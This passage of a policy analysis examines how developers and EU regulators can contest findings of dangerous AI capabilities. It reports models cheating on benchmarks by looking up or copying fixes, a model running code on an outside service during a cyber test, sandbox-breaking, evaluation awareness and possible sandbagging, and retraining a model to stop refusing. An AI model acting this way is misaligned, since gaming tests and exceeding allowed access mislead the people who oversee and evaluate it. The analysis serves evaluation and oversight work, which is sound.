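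Even a long record may omit the evidence of cheating. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which asks AI agents to build other agents, uses auditing software that inspects the finished code, any extra files, the execution logs and the log of the conversation that produced the code. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) checked its cheating detector against the rulings of another benchmark's auditors on 90 runs. The detector flagged 10 of the 11 runs the auditors had ruled to be cheating. It missed the other because the script that prepared the training data was not in the record. A provider disputing a finding by the European Commission would first have to obtain such records, which is a matter for EU procedure.

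Whether human help invalidates a finding depends on what the threshold measures. One route to OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity is automating whole attacks. If an expert tells the model which of forty servers to attack, the run does not show that the model can automate a whole attack. If the threshold measures how much a model helps a skilled attacker, the expert belongs in the test. Help can also come before the run starts, so the log has to cover how people prepared the task as well as what they typed during the run. The *UserSWE* auditors, for example, check whether the task prompt has exposed wording or links from the original bug report.

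The version at issue can be hard to identify from its name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while the July version remained in Codex, the company's coding product. Both versions had the same name, and OpenAI distinguished them by month. A September report that "GPT-5.6 Sol" had crossed a threshold would not have been specific enough to contest or enforce.

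METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to one that OpenAI called "railfree". If a positive finding comes from a version without the usual restraints, a developer may object that no customer can use that version. The objection is good if the threshold concerns the public product, but weak if it concerns what a thief could do with the weights.

The argument that a task does not represent the capability is the most open-ended. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work because each is self-contained and has a clear result that software can check. It found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR (2026) had also noted in January that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software and research tasks. So even a legitimate 270-hour horizon would not show that a model could replace a researcher for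 seven weeks.

METR has since changed its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research.

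These reasons cast doubt on a broad finding about automated research, but they would not help a developer contest a narrower one. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if it already had access and somebody directed it to attack. It added that real company networks are larger and more complex. A developer would struggle to refute a finding with those limits, but a regulator would have to show that such an attack is enough to cross the threshold.

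### Leaked answers and broken tests

Two audits by OpenAI show how these faults affect widely used benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older benchmark. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project, and the model must write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. People originally wrote those tests to check one particular fix.

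OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

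The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI chose to examine problems that o3 often failed, so the rate of 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362. Examining failures also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Checking a positive finding requires examining the successes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that transcript audits raised the most serious kind of flag on tasks that agents had passed as well as on tasks they had failed.

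OpenAI also tested whether models had seen the answers. It used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

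A broken test can favor a model that has seen leaked information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem did not explicitly call for. The model's reasoning included a recollection that the project had added this parameter in a later version. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed, so such a test could rank the less able of two models higher.

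OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

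Some of the benchmark's tests accepted incomplete work, while others rejected correct work. In 9.4% of the tasks, the fault engineers named most often was that the tests pass incomplete work. By their count, about another 25% of tasks had other faults, mostly tests that are too strict or prompts that omit or misstate what the tests require. If models could not pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. Either models can pass some of those tasks with a good guess, or some models had information they should not have had.

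The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the logs of past code changes).

Contamination is especially hard to verify in a dispute over dangerous capabilities, because only the developer can search the training data. If the developer claims that the answers leaked, a regulator should ask to see the result of that search, or write new tasks and repeat the test. Tests that reject correct answers pose the opposite danger, since they help a developer report that its model is below a threshold. OpenAI dropped one of its own tests for AI self-improvement from the GPT-5.6 evaluation partly because some of its problems were unsolvable under test conditions, which meant that failing them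 was never evidence that a model lacked the capability.

### What cheating shows about a model

A successful objection to a positive finding removes the evidence for it but doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a study by Cursor, a company with its own coding model. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix, in the project's history or on the web, in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

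About 55 points of the original score came from fixes the model had looked up, but removing access to them lowered the score by only 14 points. If the other successes held steady, the model could still pass about three quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer. Some of those passes may have come from memory or from lenient tests. Even so, if the threshold had been 70%, a developer could have proved that most of the recorded successes were invalid and the model would still have scored above it.

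The usual practice of scoring cheating as zero is cautious on a leaderboard but suspect in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a low score favours the developer. OpenAI gives cheating runs a zero in one of its tests for AI self-improvement. That is reasonable for measuring whether the model did the task properly, but a developer that wants to claim that a model lacks the capability should close the shortcut and run the task again.

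Cheating can itself be evidence of a dangerous capability. Extracting hidden source code or planting exploits in a submission is a kind of hacking, so a developer would offer little reassurance by answering a finding about cyberattacks with the explanation that its model had broken into the test. UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on cyber tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service with non-sensitive credentials and triggered a security alert at the institute.

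But if a regulator thinks the cheating shows a hacking capability, it needs a new finding that applies the threshold for hacking and includes evidence of how difficult the exploit was. It can't keep the old score and change the reason for it, because finding an answer key is not evidence that a model can do weeks of AI research. Difficulty matters because a model that opens an answer file left in its working folder has done very little, while one that uses an unknown flaw it found to get out of a well-secured environment has done something many cyber evaluations are designed to detect. The developer can contest the new finding on any of the same grounds as the old one.

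METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, but warned that later models might seem better behaved because they had learned to evade detection. Transformer is less reassured, citing tests by Apollo Research, another safety group, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have been aware without writing it down. If models also learn to hide their shortcuts, a clean transcript will be weaker support for a positive finding.

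For now, models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, in a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, the rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios test for this behaviour, so the rates in ordinary evaluations may be lower. Rerunning the same procedure can rarely refute a positive finding, but reading the transcripts could easily refute one about a model at the upper end, even if every rerun produced the same score.

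## Biological risk: how developers support a claim of absence

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated company network and read the transcript to see how it got in. In biology they are limited to harmless proxy tasks, and the danger also depends on what people can physically do in a laboratory, which no transcript records. A developer that wants to claim its model gives no dangerous help in biology has to rely on indirect evidence, or apply the safeguards without settling the question.

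### A trial with novices

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five harmless tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

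Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time, so the trial found no statistically significant benefit.

The trial's result is much weaker than a finding of no benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

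Some of the other results favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison does, but it deserves less trust because the analysis was not planned in advance. It is also an average over tasks, and a real project could fail at its hardest step.

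### What a finding of no effect would require

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a trial without a significant result should face an *equivalence test* before anyone cites it as evidence of safety. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Let U be the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, and let L and H be the lowest and highest values of U that they would regard as harmless. The usual method, two one-sided tests, tries to reject two hypotheses:

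- U ≤ L
- U ≥ H

If researchers can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they may conclude that the effect lies between the bounds. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for U fits entirely between L and H. Only the upper bound matters for safety, because a model that makes attackers less successful doesn't add risk.

In an ordinary trial, a small sample helps a developer that hopes to find no effect. An equivalence test removes this advantage, because a small sample gives a wide confidence interval and the developer fails to show that the effect is small.

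Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. Hong's trial would have excluded a fivefold increase, but not a doubling. The choice of bound also determines how many participants a trial needs. If 6.6% of unaided novices succeed and the model makes no difference, then by the usual approximation a trial would need about 640 people in each group for a 95% chance of excluding a doubling, and about 120 for the same chance of excluding a fivefold increase. A developer that picked its bound after seeing the results could pick one that its trial had excluded.

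The result of such a trial also depends on how well its participants prompt the models. The novices chose their own prompts, and many got little out of the models. Two in five never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Novices who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may overestimate the help that untrained people get, and that their own trial may underestimate what more practised novices could do. Clumsy prompting is a realistic part of the test if a threshold concerns ordinary novices, but a flaw if it concerns the most that anyone could extract. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

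Developers can also use the trial to contest some positive findings. The models scored well on written biology tests but helped much less in the laboratory than those scores might suggest. If a regulator relied only on written tests when announcing that a model could help novices make a weapon, the developer could fairly reply that the tests do not measure what novices achieve. But the developer could not use this trial to show that the model gives novices no help.

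A finding that one generation of models gave users limited help does not establish a limit for the next, even on harmless tasks. The participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. These models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models may make these mistakes less often, and people may get better at using them.

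Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can run a months-long human trial for every release. They propose using past trials to fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and for models with worrying forecasts. This could work, but the regression needs data from a reasonable number of laboratory trials, and Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either very small or short.

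### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with published weights. Anyone can retrain such models, and the developer can't recall them or filter their answers. Before release, OpenAI therefore needed a finding of absence that would still hold after attackers had modified the models, because it couldn't rely on safeguards to cover an uncertain capability.

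In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what an attacker would do. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model further with the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

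One round of training rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. The model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team wrote extra training material for that task. The team trained a separate version on 264 hacking puzzles.

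OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its own o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, the company used a version of o3 that did not refuse. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

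Hacking practice barely improved the model's results. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general faults such as poor time management. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training.

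This is much better evidence than a low score from the released model would have been. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking the majority answer from several runs, but this did not help on the two biology tests they checked. They list several changes that might have raised the scores further, including a better harness, more varied training data and further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

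The conclusion about gpt-oss depends heavily on o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained gpt-oss model was no better than o3 overall, so it was probably below High too. If a stronger retest showed that o3 was High, the finding about gpt-oss would lose most of its support. A positive control would have helped, but the paper names o3 as its closed comparison model, not ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though that did not establish that it was.

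The comparison with other open-weight models is cautious in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they probably underestimated their capabilities and exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. Even a small lead can add to the risk, however. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open-weight models to High without any one release standing out.

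Outsiders had a limited part in the study. SecureBio helped run its own tests, and both SecureBio and METR gave feedback, but an internal OpenAI group made the finding. Because the weights are published, critics can try a stronger retest without asking permission, but repeating OpenAI's procedure is harder. OpenAI described its training only in outline, used some private data and did not release the retrained models, so critics could not check whether it had carried out the procedure properly.

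### Safeguards without a finding

Developers that keep a model on their own servers also have the option of applying the safeguards as though it had crossed the threshold, without claiming that it has.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier Anthropic model, including stronger cybersecurity, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 protections are for models that could substantially increase the ability of people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use biological and similar weapons. In the company's own tests, Opus 4 advised novices better than earlier models had. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in remarks reproduced by Longterm Wiki that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous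 flu.

Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which, according to Wallace and colleagues, "has been treated as High capability" in biology and chemistry. Treating ChatGPT agent as High commits OpenAI to the safeguards that a High model needs before release, but leaves open whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

Hong's trial does not show whether these decisions were right. Participants could use Opus 4, but they could also switch freely between companies' models, so the trial did not isolate the effect of Opus 4. The average benefit was modest, but the trial could not rule out a doubling of success.

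Under a precautionary classification, the developer has already applied safeguards, so a regulator does not need a finding of presence to get them. If the developer later wants to remove them, it has to defend the finding of absence that it could not support at release.

Companies sometimes replace "cannot rule out" with a positive finding. Within a month of its August 2026 statement about Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. It did so in the post *Path to Astra: critical capabilities and frontier safeguards*, which ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of changes to companies' documents, dates to 1 September.

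### Anthropic's claim about novel weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution but finds that it does not have CB-2 capabilities.

The card supports the negative finding mainly by comparison. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company had already judged to be below CB-2. It also failed to improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and the company says these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. As with gpt-oss and o3, the newer finding depends on an older one. If someone got Mythos 5.1 to perform at the CB-2 level,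 both findings would be in doubt.

The older finding may not be secure. In June, Anthropic said its CB-2 judgement was much less clear for the previous model, Mythos 5, than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, the company relied heavily on experts, possibly fewer than ten, who judged the model's strategic thinking, ideas and technical advice. Expert judgement may be the best evidence available about such skills, but a small group can try only a few ways of working with a model.

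In one automated test, Mythos 5.1 had to analyse and design genetic sequences with a budget of two hours of tool calls and one million tokens. That budget may have been too small. Anthropic could check this by reporting scores at larger budgets.

The wording of the threshold has changed as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old description covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but a model that gives skilled teams substantial help without replacing their best experts seems closer to the old description than to the new one. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 fits that case fairly well. A critic who disputes the negative finding therefore has to say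 which wording they are judging it against.

Outside testing of Opus 5.5 does not settle the question about CB-2. METR had access to the model for ten business days and studied its effect on AI research. METR states that it did not intend this work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its results are not evidence about CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design as an external tester but does not say what Frontier Design examined.

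The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has questioned how much the disqualifying weaknesses should count. His post *Claude Opus 5* reviews an earlier model whose faults included needless checking of its own work and over-engineering. Anthropic had given that model lighter biology safeguards than Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that it sells to the public with extra protections. Mowshowitz asks why Fable needs the heavier safeguards if Opus 5 does not. Both faults also look like ones that a better prompt or harness might reduce, so they are less reassuring than a lack of knowledge would be. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable, even though it maintained its negative finding on CB-2.

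Anthropic released another model, Mythos 5.2, in November and did not treat it as CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks what score would be high enough to change that judgement. The question is fair, because a negative finding is hard to contest if the developer has not stated what result would overturn it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models' outputs expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model. This does not show that the models underperformed on biology tests, but it makes deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) harder to dismiss.

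### What precaution costs

Critics can object that precaution burdens harmless work, and the experience with Fable supports them. When Anthropic launched Fable in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, and a biologist could trigger the safeguards far more often.

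Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.1 started from Fable 5's reduced rate, the two changes removed about 90% of the original biology blocks.

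Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If that is true, the blocks removed in the update had hindered researchers while doing little to stop attackers; otherwise, the update weakened protection. The latest version still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5, though organisations doing legitimate research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

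In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the early safeguards, though he finds their scope sometimes comically broad. He thinks users were never going to get Mythos without restrictions, so the practical alternative was to keep using a weaker model for everything, rather than only for the small share of requests that triggered a block. This argument is good for most users but weaker for those whose work is mostly biology.

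The main argument for precaution is that a missed capability costs much more than an unnecessary safeguard. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, M the cost of releasing it unprotected if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards prevent a fraction f of the harm, they are worth applying when

p > C / (f × M)

Suppose that M is a hundred times C. Perfect safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability p that the model has the capability is above 1%, and safeguards that prevent half the harm are worthwhile if p is above 2%. A developer can therefore justify such safeguards without a positive finding if it can't show that p is below a few per cent, which is very hard to show with trials like Hong's.

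The same formula shows why precaution can't always replace evidence. If the response is to halt development or permanently withhold a model's weights, C is much larger, so the developer needs a higher p to justify it. The developer may also err in its own favour when doing the calculation, because it loses revenue from safeguards that annoy customers, while most of the harm from a missed capability would fall on the public.

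The other objection is that precaution lets developers avoid finding out how much their models help novices. A company that treats its model as CB-1 never has to publish an estimate of that help, so it looks careful while nobody learns whether the safeguards are too strict or too weak. Precaution at one threshold also doesn't support a negative finding at the next. Having chosen precaution on CB-1, Anthropic still has to defend a harder claim on CB-2, where it has to assess expert skills instead of basic laboratory help.

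Developers helped to fund one such trial, Hong's, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. The trial took place in the same summer as the decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. But a company that wanted to use a trial to justify lifting its safeguards would need one much larger than Hong's to rule out even a doubling of novices' success, and it might be selling a new model before the results came in. Continuing to treat the model as dangerous is cheaper than running such a trial.

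## European Union law: what a provider may contest and what the Commission may reopen

In most of the cases so far, the developer decided what should follow from a finding about its own model. The European Union's AI Act gives part of that decision to the European Commission, which can test a model, ask the developer to make it safer or withdraw it, and fine a developer that breaks the rules. Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is a *provider*. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of the enforcement.

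### From a capability to a legal consequence

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a capability finding can change whether a general-purpose model is classed as having *systemic risk*. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by suitable tools and benchmarks, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act also presumes these capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), so a model can enter the class before anyone has tested it. Its provider must then assess and reduce the systemic risks and keep the model secure.

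Under Article 93, the Commission may also request that a provider meet certain general obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, which is a lower standard than proof that the model has the capability. A worrying report from METR could prompt such an evaluation but could not replace it. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model does not require this evaluation and need only be necessary and appropriate.

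Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it must have done one of these things:

- broken the Act's rules
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it misleadingly
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation

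Having a dangerous capability is not itself a breach. A provider whose model can break into company networks need not have broken any rule, as long as it assessed the risk, reduced it and answered the Commission truthfully. But a capability finding can be evidence of a breach. If the AI Office needs only a week to get a model to do something its provider had reported it could not do, the Commission may argue that the provider assessed the risk negligently.

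The provider can argue that the model lacks the capability, or that the provider's assessment was reasonable at the time even though it missed the capability. The second argument can succeed even if the first fails, because a harness that appears in June does not show that a test in March was negligent.

The Code of Practice is the obvious standard for judging what was reasonable. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed it, and under Article 101 the Commission has to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Under the Code, a provider's elicitation has to match both what relevant misusers could do and how the model is expected to be used. A provider that tested with a bare prompt while customers and criminals were running the model in public agent harnesses would have failed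 on both counts. A provider that keeps its weights secure and offers no fine-tuning has a better defence, because it can argue that no relevant misuser could fine-tune the model. The AI Office can fine-tune the model, so it might find the capability without showing that the provider broke the Code. The Office's best reply would be that a thief or an insider could get the weights.

### Article 52 puts the burden on the provider

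Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model acquiring high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will. A provider whose own stronger retest reveals such capabilities would therefore have to notify the Commission.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines let a provider base this argument on the model's capabilities. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the argument and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

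So the provider has to prove something very close to a negative finding, which is harder to establish than a positive one. A provider whose huge training run went badly could still do this by showing that, on every test it tries, the model scores far below smaller models that nobody considers risky. A provider whose model is only slightly worse than the leading ones probably could not.

Putting the burden on the provider seems fair, because a mistaken classification mostly means the provider has to do some extra risk assessments and security work. The same burden would be much harder to defend if the finding led to a recall.

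The Commission can also designate a model itself. The provider must then wait six months before asking it to reassess the designation, and another six months before asking again if the Commission maintains it. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation decision, and the Commission may still decline to reassess.

Suppose a designation relied on a benchmark, and a month later the provider discovers that the model had copied its answers from a leaked file. It is unclear under Article 52 whether this discovery counts as a new reason, because the leak itself predates the designation. Even if it does, the provider has to wait five more months. That delay makes sense for a provider that only wants to submit more failed runs, but not for one that can prove the original successes were false.

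### How the Commission gets to test a model

The Commission can start by requesting documents under Article 91. Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office may do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

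The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

An evaluation begins with a decision that specifies how the provider must give access, under what conditions and by when. The decision may also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot hinder the test with a slow connection. Access can include source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may match or exceed what the provider's employees have, as long as it is appropriate to the evaluation's purpose.

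Outside evaluators usually get far less access. With a model's weights, the AI Office could fine-tune the model or edit its internal activity, which were the methods that worked best in the experiments with hidden capabilities. The regulation mentions neither technique, and the AI Office would need the staff and computing power to use them.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Logs might help the provider learn to pass the tests, but disabling them leaves it without its own record of a test that the Commission may later use against it.

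The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider, among other things, their contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. The provider may submit reasoned observations that an expert lacks the required qualities, and the Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. The provider has no comparable opportunity to comment on the elicitation procedure before the test.

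### Hearings before a recall or an interim measure

Article 93 does not mention a hearing. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure, but it does not have to. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can also offer commitments.

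A right to a hearing probably comes from Article 94 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market-surveillance regulation to model providers, with the necessary adjustments. Article 18, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order. Before acting, the authority must give the company an appropriate period of at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

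The better reading is that the provider has a right to respond before the Commission makes a request under Article 93. The Commission could object that it only "requests" something under that article, but the objection is weak because a provider that ignores the request risks a fine, and a recall could cost it more than the fine would. No court seems to have ruled on this.

Even on that reading, a provider facing a recall has weaker rights than one facing a fine. It may have only ten working days to respond, and the implementing regulation gives it no access to the Commission's file at that stage. It might rely directly on the right of access to one's file in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it would have to argue for that right while its time to respond was running out.

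The Commission can act faster still by ordering *interim measures*, which may include keeping a model off the market. It may order them before opening proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding (one that looks justified at first sight) that the provider infringed the Act, but evidence of a dangerous capability is not enough on its own.

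The regulation does not give the provider a hearing before an interim measure. Article 94 of the Act may fill this gap too, but its exception for urgent cases would usually apply.

### Replying to preliminary findings

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its *preliminary findings*, the provisional case against the provider. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It may ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline passes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

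The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters a page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so the provider can attach transcripts and test results. A document containing malware is treated as not received, although the Commission has to warn the sender and allow time to fix the problem. In a dispute about a model's hacking ability, the best evidence may be an exploit that the model wrote, and the provider would need a safe way to submit it.

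Access to the file starts only after the provider has received the preliminary findings. It comes in layers:

- The provider itself gets every document that the findings mention, after the Commission has removed business secrets and other confidential information.
- A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can usually see the rest of the file without redactions. They must not work for the provider and may not tell it what the documents contain.
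- Nobody on the provider's side has a right to the Commission's internal documents and correspondence, or to those of the scientific panel. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

The regulation does not define "internal documents", so it is unclear whether they include the AI Office's prompts, harness code and transcripts. The provider has the strongest claim to see the transcripts if the preliminary findings mention them. If the findings mention only a summary report, the Commission might treat the transcripts as internal, and the provider could not check them for shortcuts, leaked answers or human help.

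If the transcripts are in the file but not in the findings, only the outside experts can read them. Those experts may not know the model as well as the provider does, and they cannot ask the provider's engineers about a suspicious run without revealing what they have read.

Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation expressly gives a provider the right to a rerun. A provider can test its own model, since it has the weights. But to repeat the Commission's test, it must know the elicitation procedure and scoring, and it may know neither. The regulation does not require the Commission to hand over its procedure in a usable form or to repeat a test while the provider watches.

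A provider should be able to read a few dozen transcripts in twenty-one days, but it may not have time to repeat a procedure that involved weeks of reinforcement learning, even if it had every detail.

### How the draft changed

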